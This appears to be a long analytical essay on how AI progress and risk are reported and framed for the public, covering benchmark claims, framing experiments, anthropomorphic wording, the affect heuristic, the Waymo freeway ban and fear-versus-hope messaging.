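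Nusca's phrase "a better search engine" was a roughly accurate description of what GPT-5 had done, but in less than three months it was out of date as a guide to what AI could do in mathematics. In January 2026, Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognized case of an AI system independently solving an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution. By August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) listed 50 conjectures resolved with substantial use of AI. Fourteen were explicitly Erdős-related, including the well-known unit-distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

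A stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), followed in September. It used 68 open problems chosen in advance, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and allowed $300 per attempt. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. A reporter could truthfully write that AI had solved important open problems or that it had failed on 97% of those it tried.

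The October mistake kept recurring. In January 2026 people credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving several Erdős problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese contest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarizes a public log of AI work on Erdős problems. The log has at least 57 entries for work done essentially by AI alone with no comparable result in the literature, and at least 24 where someone later found one.

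### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary models on easy puzzles but beat them on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds failed every time. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit.

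"The Illusion of Thinking" spread as a claim that AI models can't really reason. Gary Marcus asked in his newsletter whether the paper was a "knockout blow" for language models, and wrote in the *Guardian* that AI systems fail at "puzzles a child can do". But the models had solved the small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that a child might solve. With eight disks, the shortest solution takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

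A small, steady error rate can look like a collapse on a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, where every move must be right. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others and regardless of the number of disks. It would solve eight disks (255 moves) about 77% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) about 36%, and twelve disks (4,095 moves) about 2%.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. Lawsen also reported that models could solve a large Tower of Hanoi if they could write a short program instead of listing every move. The reply also spread further than it should have. Lawsen had written it partly as a joke, and neither of its arguments explains why models failed at smaller river-crossing puzzles that have solutions and need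 only about a dozen moves.

The Apple researchers found a real weakness in several models that were working without tools in early 2025. In their abstract, they said the results raised questions about how models reason, but their title went much further. Wilson, in a paper about careful communication, summarized them as arguing that such models cannot think, then objected that people also fail at sufficiently complex tasks and nobody concludes that people can't think.

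### "95% of AI pilots fail"

Two months later, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, produced an even more popular number. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. *Fortune* reported in its headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing.

The report found that about 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore included organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organizations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, or four in five of those that ran one.

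The exaggeration in *Fortune* came from the report itself, which opened by saying that 95% of organizations were getting no return but elsewhere applied the figure to pilots. Its evidence came from a small sample that may not represent companies in general. A missing financial return also doesn't show that the technology failed, since a firm may have chosen the wrong task or never measured the result. A fair summary would have been that few of the organizations studied could yet point to a large gain from custom AI tools.

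### A frightening result, reported with restraint

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

The same month, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack does not break the two main American standards, but it expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue switching to the new encryption. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

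The news site The Record ran the headline "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say". This prevented a panic but left out that the panel expected the attack to improve. The site soon reported in another headline that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed a "new encryption threat". The second headline was about separate, unpublished discoveries concerning encryption already in use. People who read only the headlines could not have known this, so the two seemed to contradict each other.

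### Whether warnings are hype

Lee Vinsel, who coined the term "criti-hype", objects to critics who accept a company's claims about its product and just replace the hopes with fears. For example, when a start-up boasts that its software can control what people buy, a critic might warn that it can also control what they think. The company gets free publicity and the critic gets an audience, but neither has checked whether the software works. Less dramatic problems, such as a faulty program that denies people welfare benefits, then get less attention. Thais similarly argues that talk of imminent human-level AI draws funding toward research on existential threats and leaves little for groups working on present harms.

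The objection is more serious when AI companies issue the warnings themselves, because calling a product dangerous enough to need special rules also implies that it is powerful and therefore worth buying.

Defenders of such warnings reply that a motive doesn't make a claim false. Warnings can also hurt a company by inviting regulation, and many come from people with nothing to sell. Society also can't always wait for proof of harm. Cryptographers replace encryption before anyone can break it, partly because spies can store stolen messages now and read them later. On this view, critics who won't discuss powerful AI for fear of advertising it leave the subject to the companies.

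Vinsel's objection is strongest against warnings based on marketing claims about what a system can do, and weakest against those based on tests that outsiders can repeat.

### Normal technology or rapid change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies must reorganize and satisfy regulators, and workers must learn, before a new capability changes much. They would consider it an exaggeration to treat a jump in exam scores as an equal jump in usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. They also doubt that a superintelligence could suddenly escape human control. They differ from the skeptics Understanding AI describes, who consider AI practically useless.

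People who expect rapid change think this comparison understates AI, because electricity could not do research on electricity. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would hardly delay this progress, since most of it happens inside AI companies. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

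The two camps therefore disagree most about whether AI can speed up AI research enough to overcome the usual obstacles. They could agree on a current test score and still accuse each other of misleading the public about what it means.

### Which way forecasts have erred

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts and found that most people had expected too little of AI. The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

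Forecasts of programming ability were also too low. Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

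Forecasts over shorter periods look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models scored 72.6%. The one large miss, on a cybersecurity test, was also an underestimate.

Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, where progress is easiest to score, and a period of unusually fast progress will make most forecasters look too cautious. Economic forecasts had mixed results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which overestimated the pace of capability progress, underestimated revenue. But Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect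 no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

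## Framing the same result in different words

A model that gets 95% of its answers right also gets 5% wrong, and anyone who reports on it has to choose which figure to print. Psychologists call this equivalence framing, which means stating the same fact in logically equivalent ways. Emphasis framing means selecting which true considerations to present. For example, one article about a medical chatbot might focus on patients who can't get an appointment, and another on who is liable when the chatbot is wrong. Both articles may be accurate, but unlike the two percentages, neither can be worked out from the other.

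### Classic experiments

The best-known test of equivalence framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the certain program, and only 22% chose it.

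A study of ground beef is closer to the case of AI accuracy scores because it tested a product label rather than a gamble. Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth (1988) found that people rated beef more favorably when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat". The difference was smaller among people who had tasted the meat. The study did not test AI, but its results suggest that "95% right" may make a model look better than "5% wrong", and that the wording may matter less to people who use the model every day.

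*Framing Theory* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) illustrates emphasis framing with a survey question about whether to allow a hate group to hold a rally. 85% were in favor when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, but only 45% were when it mentioned the risk of violence. This change is easier to defend than the one in the disease problem, because a reminder of possible violence gives people a new reason to object to the rally, while "400 will die" and "200 will be saved" describe the same outcome.

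Outside experiments, people often encounter both frames. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, who ran the rally survey, found that people who heard both considerations mostly sided with the values they already held. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested various mixtures of frames. They found that how convincing a frame was mattered more than how often people encountered it, and that a weak argument could backfire when a strong one opposed it. These studies concerned political issues, but if their findings also apply to AI, an experiment in which each person reads only one article about AI will overstate that article's effect on people who also read its critics.

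### One error rate, seven wordings

Suppose an AI tool reads invoices and enters the amounts into a company's accounts. In a test on 1,000 invoices, the old version got 40 wrong and the new version got 20 wrong. The company handles 5,000 invoices a month. If the test invoices are typical, all of these statements are true:

| What the statement gives | Wording |
|---|---|
| Share right | "98% accurate, up from 96%" |
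| Share wrong | "Wrong 2% of the time, down from 4%" |
| Count out of 100 | "Wrong on 2 invoices in 100, down from 4" |
| Relative change in errors | "Half as many errors" |
| Absolute change in errors | "Error rate down by 2 percentage points" |
| Relative change in right answers | "2.1% more invoices right" |
| Count for this company | "About 100 wrong invoices a month instead of 200" |

When a system's accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, it makes half as many errors. The improvement looks small when reported as accuracy and large when reported as errors. The larger impression is fair for a clerk who corrects the mistakes, since that work has halved. Accuracy that is already close to 100% has little room to rise, so even a large drop in errors barely changes it.

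However, "half as many errors" leaves out the starting error rate. It would be true of a fall from 40% to 20%, or from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The company would have to check every invoice at an error rate of 20%, but might reasonably stop checking at 2 in 10,000. A relative change isn't logically equivalent to the pair of rates behind it, because a reader can't recover them from it.

The phrase "accuracy rose by 2%" is ambiguous. If a model started at 20%, the phrase could mean a rise of 2 percentage points, to 22%, or a rise of 2% of the old figure, to 20.4%.

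In *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (2011), Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of how health risks are presented. People saw a relative reduction in risk as larger than the equivalent absolute reduction and found it more persuasive, although they understood the two about equally well. The size of the denominator can also mislead. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi found that students rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high. These results probably apply to AI error rates too, because they concern how people read numbers. But the studies were about health risks, and readers may care less about an AI error such as a wrong invoice than about a risk of death.

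For the invoice tool, "wrong on 2 invoices in 100, down from 4" gives the reader the current reliability and the improvement. The company can work out the other figures from it.

### What a score is compared with

Choosing a comparator, the person or system against which a report measures an AI model, is a form of emphasis framing, and it can change the message more than rewording the score does. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard medical cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. The study appeared in *Science* the same day.

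*의사보다 낫네* ("Better than doctors"), by the Korean journalist Park (2026), gives two more comparisons from the study. Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the same cases right. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system got 80% right and physicians got 47%.

| Comparison | AI right | Physicians right | Ratio of right answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
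| Hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | About 3.7 | 61 |
| Hard cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 |

The system did about equally well in every row, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the physicians' scores. An Indian news site used the most flattering comparison in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which fits the physicians who could look things up. Revell's headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), specifies both the kind of doctor and the kind of case. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft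 Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) continued "Than Real Doctors", and only the summary mentioned that the test was a simulation.

The "four times" figure dates from 2025, when Microsoft first described the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported 80% accuracy for the system and 20% for physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those 21 physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, conditions under which few doctors practice. When physicians in the 2026 study could use textbooks and the web, the system's advantage fell to 2.3 times, which is still very large.

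The test also differs from a doctor's normal work. Nori and colleagues took 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as challenges for doctors. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers and invents plausible results for tests the real patient never had. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5, which means any error would hardly change the patient's treatment, counts as correct. Every case has a published diagnosis, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

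Park also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners, while in a hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. The comparison is still useful, since patients with rare diseases often see a generalist first, but it doesn't show that the system beats the best care a hospital can provide.

A different comparator changes what the system seems to be good at. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model working alone got 78.6% of cases right. When MAI-DxO directed the same model to act as a panel of doctors, the score rose only to 79.9%, but the estimated cost of tests and visits fell from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. Compared with physicians, the system stood out for its accuracy, but compared with the model inside it, the main gain was in cost. (A more expensive setting reached 85.5%, and weaker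 models gained more from the panel. The average gain was 11 points.)

A hospital would want to compare doctors who use the system with similar doctors who don't, and to know what happens to their patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients. Until that study has results, a fair one-sentence report would be that in simulations of unusually hard cases, the system found the diagnosis 83% of the time and generalists with reference materials found it 36% of the time.

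### Words that make AI sound human or mechanical

Writers can also change how a system seems without mentioning its performance. They can call the same software "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm" or "a computer program", and write that it "understands" a contract or "processes" one. An article from Brookings, an American think tank, warns that human-like terms lead people to treat AI systems as independent decision-makers rather than as tools that people and institutions build. If so, such terms would exaggerate what a system can do and hide who is responsible for it.

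Experiments only partly support this worry. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the term used for automated decision-making systems in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Researchers who use different terms may therefore get different results even when they study the same system.

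In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) tested whole descriptions rather than names. They had 954 people read about fictitious AI products. Some participants read descriptions with human-like language, which credited the product with thought, agency or conversation, and others read versions without it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like language. The effect seemed to depend on the product and the kind of human-like language, and it varied with age.

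Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) combined this kind of wording with emphasis framing in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. In their first experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than physicians did. The article had either a progress frame, which stressed benefits to society, or a risk frame, which stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability. It also described the chatbot in human-like terms (empathy and warmth), in machine-like terms (precision and objectivity), or in neither.

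Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The table, calculated from the study's coefficients, shows how much trust in each version differed from trust in the risk-framed article that used neither description.

| | Neither description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk frame | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress frame | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Silva Luna and colleagues report that progress framing raised trust by 0.43 points when the article did not describe the chatbot as warm or precise. When it did, the choice of frame made almost no difference. Trust was lowest for the risk-framed article without such a description. Any one source of reassurance raised it by about 0.3 to 0.5 points, and adding another raised it no further. The estimates for human-like wording are the least certain because they were not statistically significant after correction for the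 number of tests.

Machine-like wording raised trust at least as much as human-like wording did, so mechanical language may not keep readers from trusting AI too much. One reason may be that "precise" and "objective" describe quality as well as style. A neutral description such as "the program produces text" might have had a different effect.

In the second experiment, 868 participants first read an article about AI and labor shortages with either a progress or a risk frame, then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some used "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and gave terse answers. The article's framing had no reliable direct effect on trust in the chatbot (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.32), though it had a very small indirect effect through fear. People felt a stronger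 sense of a personal relationship with Kai, by 0.54 points, but they trusted it no more than InfoBot.

The weaker effect of framing fits the beef result, since people who have tried a product can judge it by more than its description. But the two experiments used different articles on different topics, so the chance to use the chatbot may not explain the difference. In both experiments, people who knew AI better, used it more and liked it more gave it higher ratings, but the wording affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

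Some participants may not have read closely. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. This would have removed about three-quarters of the respondents, so they relaxed the rule before analyzing the data.

These experiments mostly measure how much people trust a system, not whether their trust is calibrated. The chatbot in the second experiment gave real answers, so researchers could have checked whether people trusted the correct ones more than the wrong ones.

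A better test of wording would use a system with a known error rate. Researchers could tell one group that the system is "95% right" and another that it is "5% wrong", then ask both how many of its next 100 answers they expect to be correct. The better wording is whichever brings estimates closer to 95, whether it raises or lowers trust.

### Is AI "a process for finding patterns in data"?

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. It made this recommendation after finding extravagant ideas about AI in two-hour interviews with 25 Americans (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021, *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*). People applied the term "AI" to almost any impressive new gadget, and many imagined that it predicted the future like a fortune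 teller. One participant suggested implanting AI chips in children at risk of abuse so that social workers could see what was happening to them.

The methods supplement to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how the institute tested the definition on 250 people. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "Results from AI are always accurate". Each then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. All five definitions mentioned finding patterns or making connections in data, and one added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. Participants' answers moved toward what the institute considers a better understanding, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed.

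This is weak evidence that the definition works. Everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group to show whether answers shift when people simply rate the same statements twice. One of the nine statements, that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, repeated what participants had just read. The institute later ran larger experiments with control groups and concluded that a definition alone does not get people to see that AI can be biased. It also warns that telling people AI isn't conscious may make AI seem free of error.

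The test also predates ChatGPT by months, because it preceded survey experiments that began in July 2022. At the time, the institute focused mainly on predictive algorithms, such as software that estimates which children are likely to end up in foster care. "Finding patterns in data" describes that software well, and it remains true of language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text during training.

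But it leaves out too much of what current AI does. Someone who knew only this definition might picture a program that sorts records and draws charts, and would have little reason to expect one that writes software, completes freelance projects or proves a theorem that mathematicians had left open. The definition in FrameWorks Institute's toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) adds that AI uses patterns to "make predictions or support decisions". This is an improvement, but "support" implies that a person makes each decision, while an AI agent may take hundreds of steps without asking anyone.

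The institute reasonably defends the definition as a simple starting point for discussing AI's effects on society, not a technical account, and says it wants people to remember that humans choose how to build and use these systems. Its researchers also consider it a success that people who had feared AI might "take over" were reassured to read that AI is not conscious. But whether AI is conscious doesn't settle what it can do or how much harm it can cause. The definition is dismissive if it calms people by making them underestimate AI, even though it is true.

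A definition could keep the mechanism and add what the models can do: "AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to write, make images, solve problems and carry out tasks." Researchers could test it against the institute's version by showing people one of the two and asking which tasks on a list current AI can do reliably. Comparing the answers with AI's test results on those tasks would show which definition gives people the more accurate picture.

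## The affect heuristic and overall feelings about AI

People often like or dislike a technology before they know much about it. Psychologists call this quick sense that something is good or bad "affect". The affect heuristic is the habit of using that one feeling to judge both risks and benefits. If readers judge AI this way, an accurate report of one limitation could change their beliefs about things the report didn't cover.

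### One feeling, two judgments

Societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so dangerous technologies that stay in use tend to be useful. Across technologies, then, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Yet the riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they usually think it is. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people base both judgments on the same overall feeling. When someone has to rate the risk of nuclear power, images of it come to mind, and these carry good or bad feelings. The person consults the overall feeling instead of weighing the evidence, so a bad feeling leads to a high rating for risk and a low one for benefits.

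If this is right, people in a hurry should show the pattern more strongly, because consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing evidence. In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and cigarettes. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest had as long as they liked. For each item, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that one rating always fell as the other rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The average was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried group. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. The evidence was weaker when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across all the items, with averages of −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of only borderline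 significance.

The second study tested whether changing people's judgment of risk would change their judgment of benefit, and vice versa. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits and described them as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text was only about safety.

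Responses varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases. Both happened in fewer than a quarter of all trials, so this is a tendency that not every reader follows.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

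| What people read | What the text left out | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

People who read about low benefits did rate the benefits much lower. They just didn't rate the risks any higher.

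Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies, so the experiments don't prove that feelings cause the pattern. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". People writing about AI face much the same practical problem under either explanation, because readers fill in what a text leaves out.

### Dread and the unknown

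Some technologies provoke stronger feelings than others. Paul Slovic, who also worked on the Finucane study, had earlier asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reduced these qualities to two main dimensions. Dread risk is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Handguns rated high on dread and low on unknown risk, microwave ovens were the reverse, and nuclear reactor accidents were high on both.

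The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic also argued that a minor accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a deadly one in a familiar system, because they take it as a sign of worse to come.

It is less clear where AI belongs on these dimensions. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a study in the same research tradition, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible effects of AI, such as creating many jobs or treating humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and gave risks less weight relative to benefits. But participants rated how likely, risky, beneficial and good each effect seemed, not how much they dreaded it or how well they thought anyone understood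 it.

AI probably rates high on unknown risk, since it is new and even specialists can't fully observe how it works. Dread is harder to guess because it presumably depends on the use. A single rating for "AI" would average people's dread of autonomous weapons with their dread of spam filters.

### From one result to a verdict on AI

The experiments on the affect heuristic were about nuclear power, gas and food preservatives, so applying their results to reports on AI's limitations is an inference. Suppose an article shows that a chatbot invents legal citations. This is a risk, and in the replication, news of high risk had the largest effect on the judgment that the news didn't mention. A reader might decide that AI is bad in general and stop using the chatbot to translate letters, which it does well. An article about a system that finds tumours early might instead persuade the reader that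 AI is safe, even if it doesn't cover privacy, hacking or how the system performs at another hospital.

The affect heuristic predicts that people who think AI is useless will like it less and so see more risk in it. In the replication, though, news of low benefits hardly changed perceived risk. The belief that AI is useless and therefore harmless more likely comes from reasoning than from the heuristic. A program that can't write working code can't write a working computer virus either, and that reasoning is sound for viruses. But some systems do harm because they work badly, such as a program that wrongly rejects welfare claims.

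In the Axios article *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, Scribner (2026) described a September 2026 Morning Consult poll that showed 1,522 American adults 65 real examples of AI helping people. The share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%. If nobody moved the other way, about a quarter of those who had not trusted AI changed their answer. The most persuasive examples included a fraud detector, a tool that flagged more than 130,000 at-risk veterans, and another that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis.

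Some of this change may be reasonable, since the success of several AI tools is evidence about AI. However, a fraud detector's record is very weak evidence of whether a chatbot will answer a tax question correctly. The poll fits the idea that people form a general judgment of AI from specific successes, but it doesn't show whether their trust became better calibrated.

It also isn't strong evidence that examples win over skeptics for long. Every example was positive, Scribner mentions no comparison group, and people who have just seen 65 success stories can guess which answer the pollster hopes for. The article also credits the top examples with a "56% bump" in trust, which seems to be the share of people who said the example made them trust AI more, not a 56-point rise. Over the year as a whole, attitudes worsened. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after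 two years of improving attitudes, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they were using it more while their views of it grew more negative.

Reporting what a system does well alongside what it does badly might leave readers less to fill in from their feelings, but it is uncertain whether this works. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 people information about both risks and benefits, but excluded this group because it couldn't be used to test the inverse relationship.

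### Waymo's freeway ban and its safety record

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two of the incidents behind the order. Three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles trying to block traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the construction zone incident happened despite corrective actions after similar ones. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

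Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of the car and the police went viral. Scenes like this may affect readers more than a crash rate does. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with identifiable victims raised it more than those with statistics.

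By Waymo's count, through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo in roughly 270 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that insurers fund, used federal crash reports to check an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For crashes of all kinds, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

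The ban and the safety record are compatible because they concern different things. The freeway incidents injured nobody, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The crash figures may also provide little information about freeways, because Waymo, in an edition of its analysis with data through March, described the human crash rates it used for comparison as rates for surface streets. An average can also hide a rare mistake that would be very serious if workers were in the way. Because the cars share software, several may make the same mistake in the same place.

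An accurate report should therefore say under what condition the cars failed, that the problem came back after attempted fixes, and that nobody was hurt. It should also give the crash rate, the comparison behind it, the kind of road it covers and who calculated it. Two sentences can cover most of this: "California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they repeatedly drove into active construction zones, though nobody was hurt in the latest incidents. By the company's count, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a comparison based on city streets."

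Readers would still not know how often Waymo's cars or human drivers enter construction zones per million freeway miles, so they couldn't tell whether Waymo is worse than people in this situation. The state doesn't need that comparison to justify its order, which requires Waymo, before its cars return, to provide evidence that they can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI risk

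Writers can also set out to provoke a feeling. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned about 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on AI risk or to join a control group. Each article explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. The fear version described only the dangers, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

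The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of people in the control group rated the risk at 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The fear article would have had a larger effect if readers had not found it less credible.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope is more persuasive than fear. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. Believing regulation would work seemed to matter even more, and the hope article strengthened that belief. The fear article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

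Roniger wrote only one article for each version and acknowledges that the articles differed in more than emotion. The study also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. It measured how far people's beliefs moved but not whether they became more accurate.

### Why a warning should include something to do

Research on health campaigns may explain why effective regulation mattered in Roniger's results. In the communication scholar Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992), people who receive a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they feel threatened, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding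 that the warning is exaggerated.

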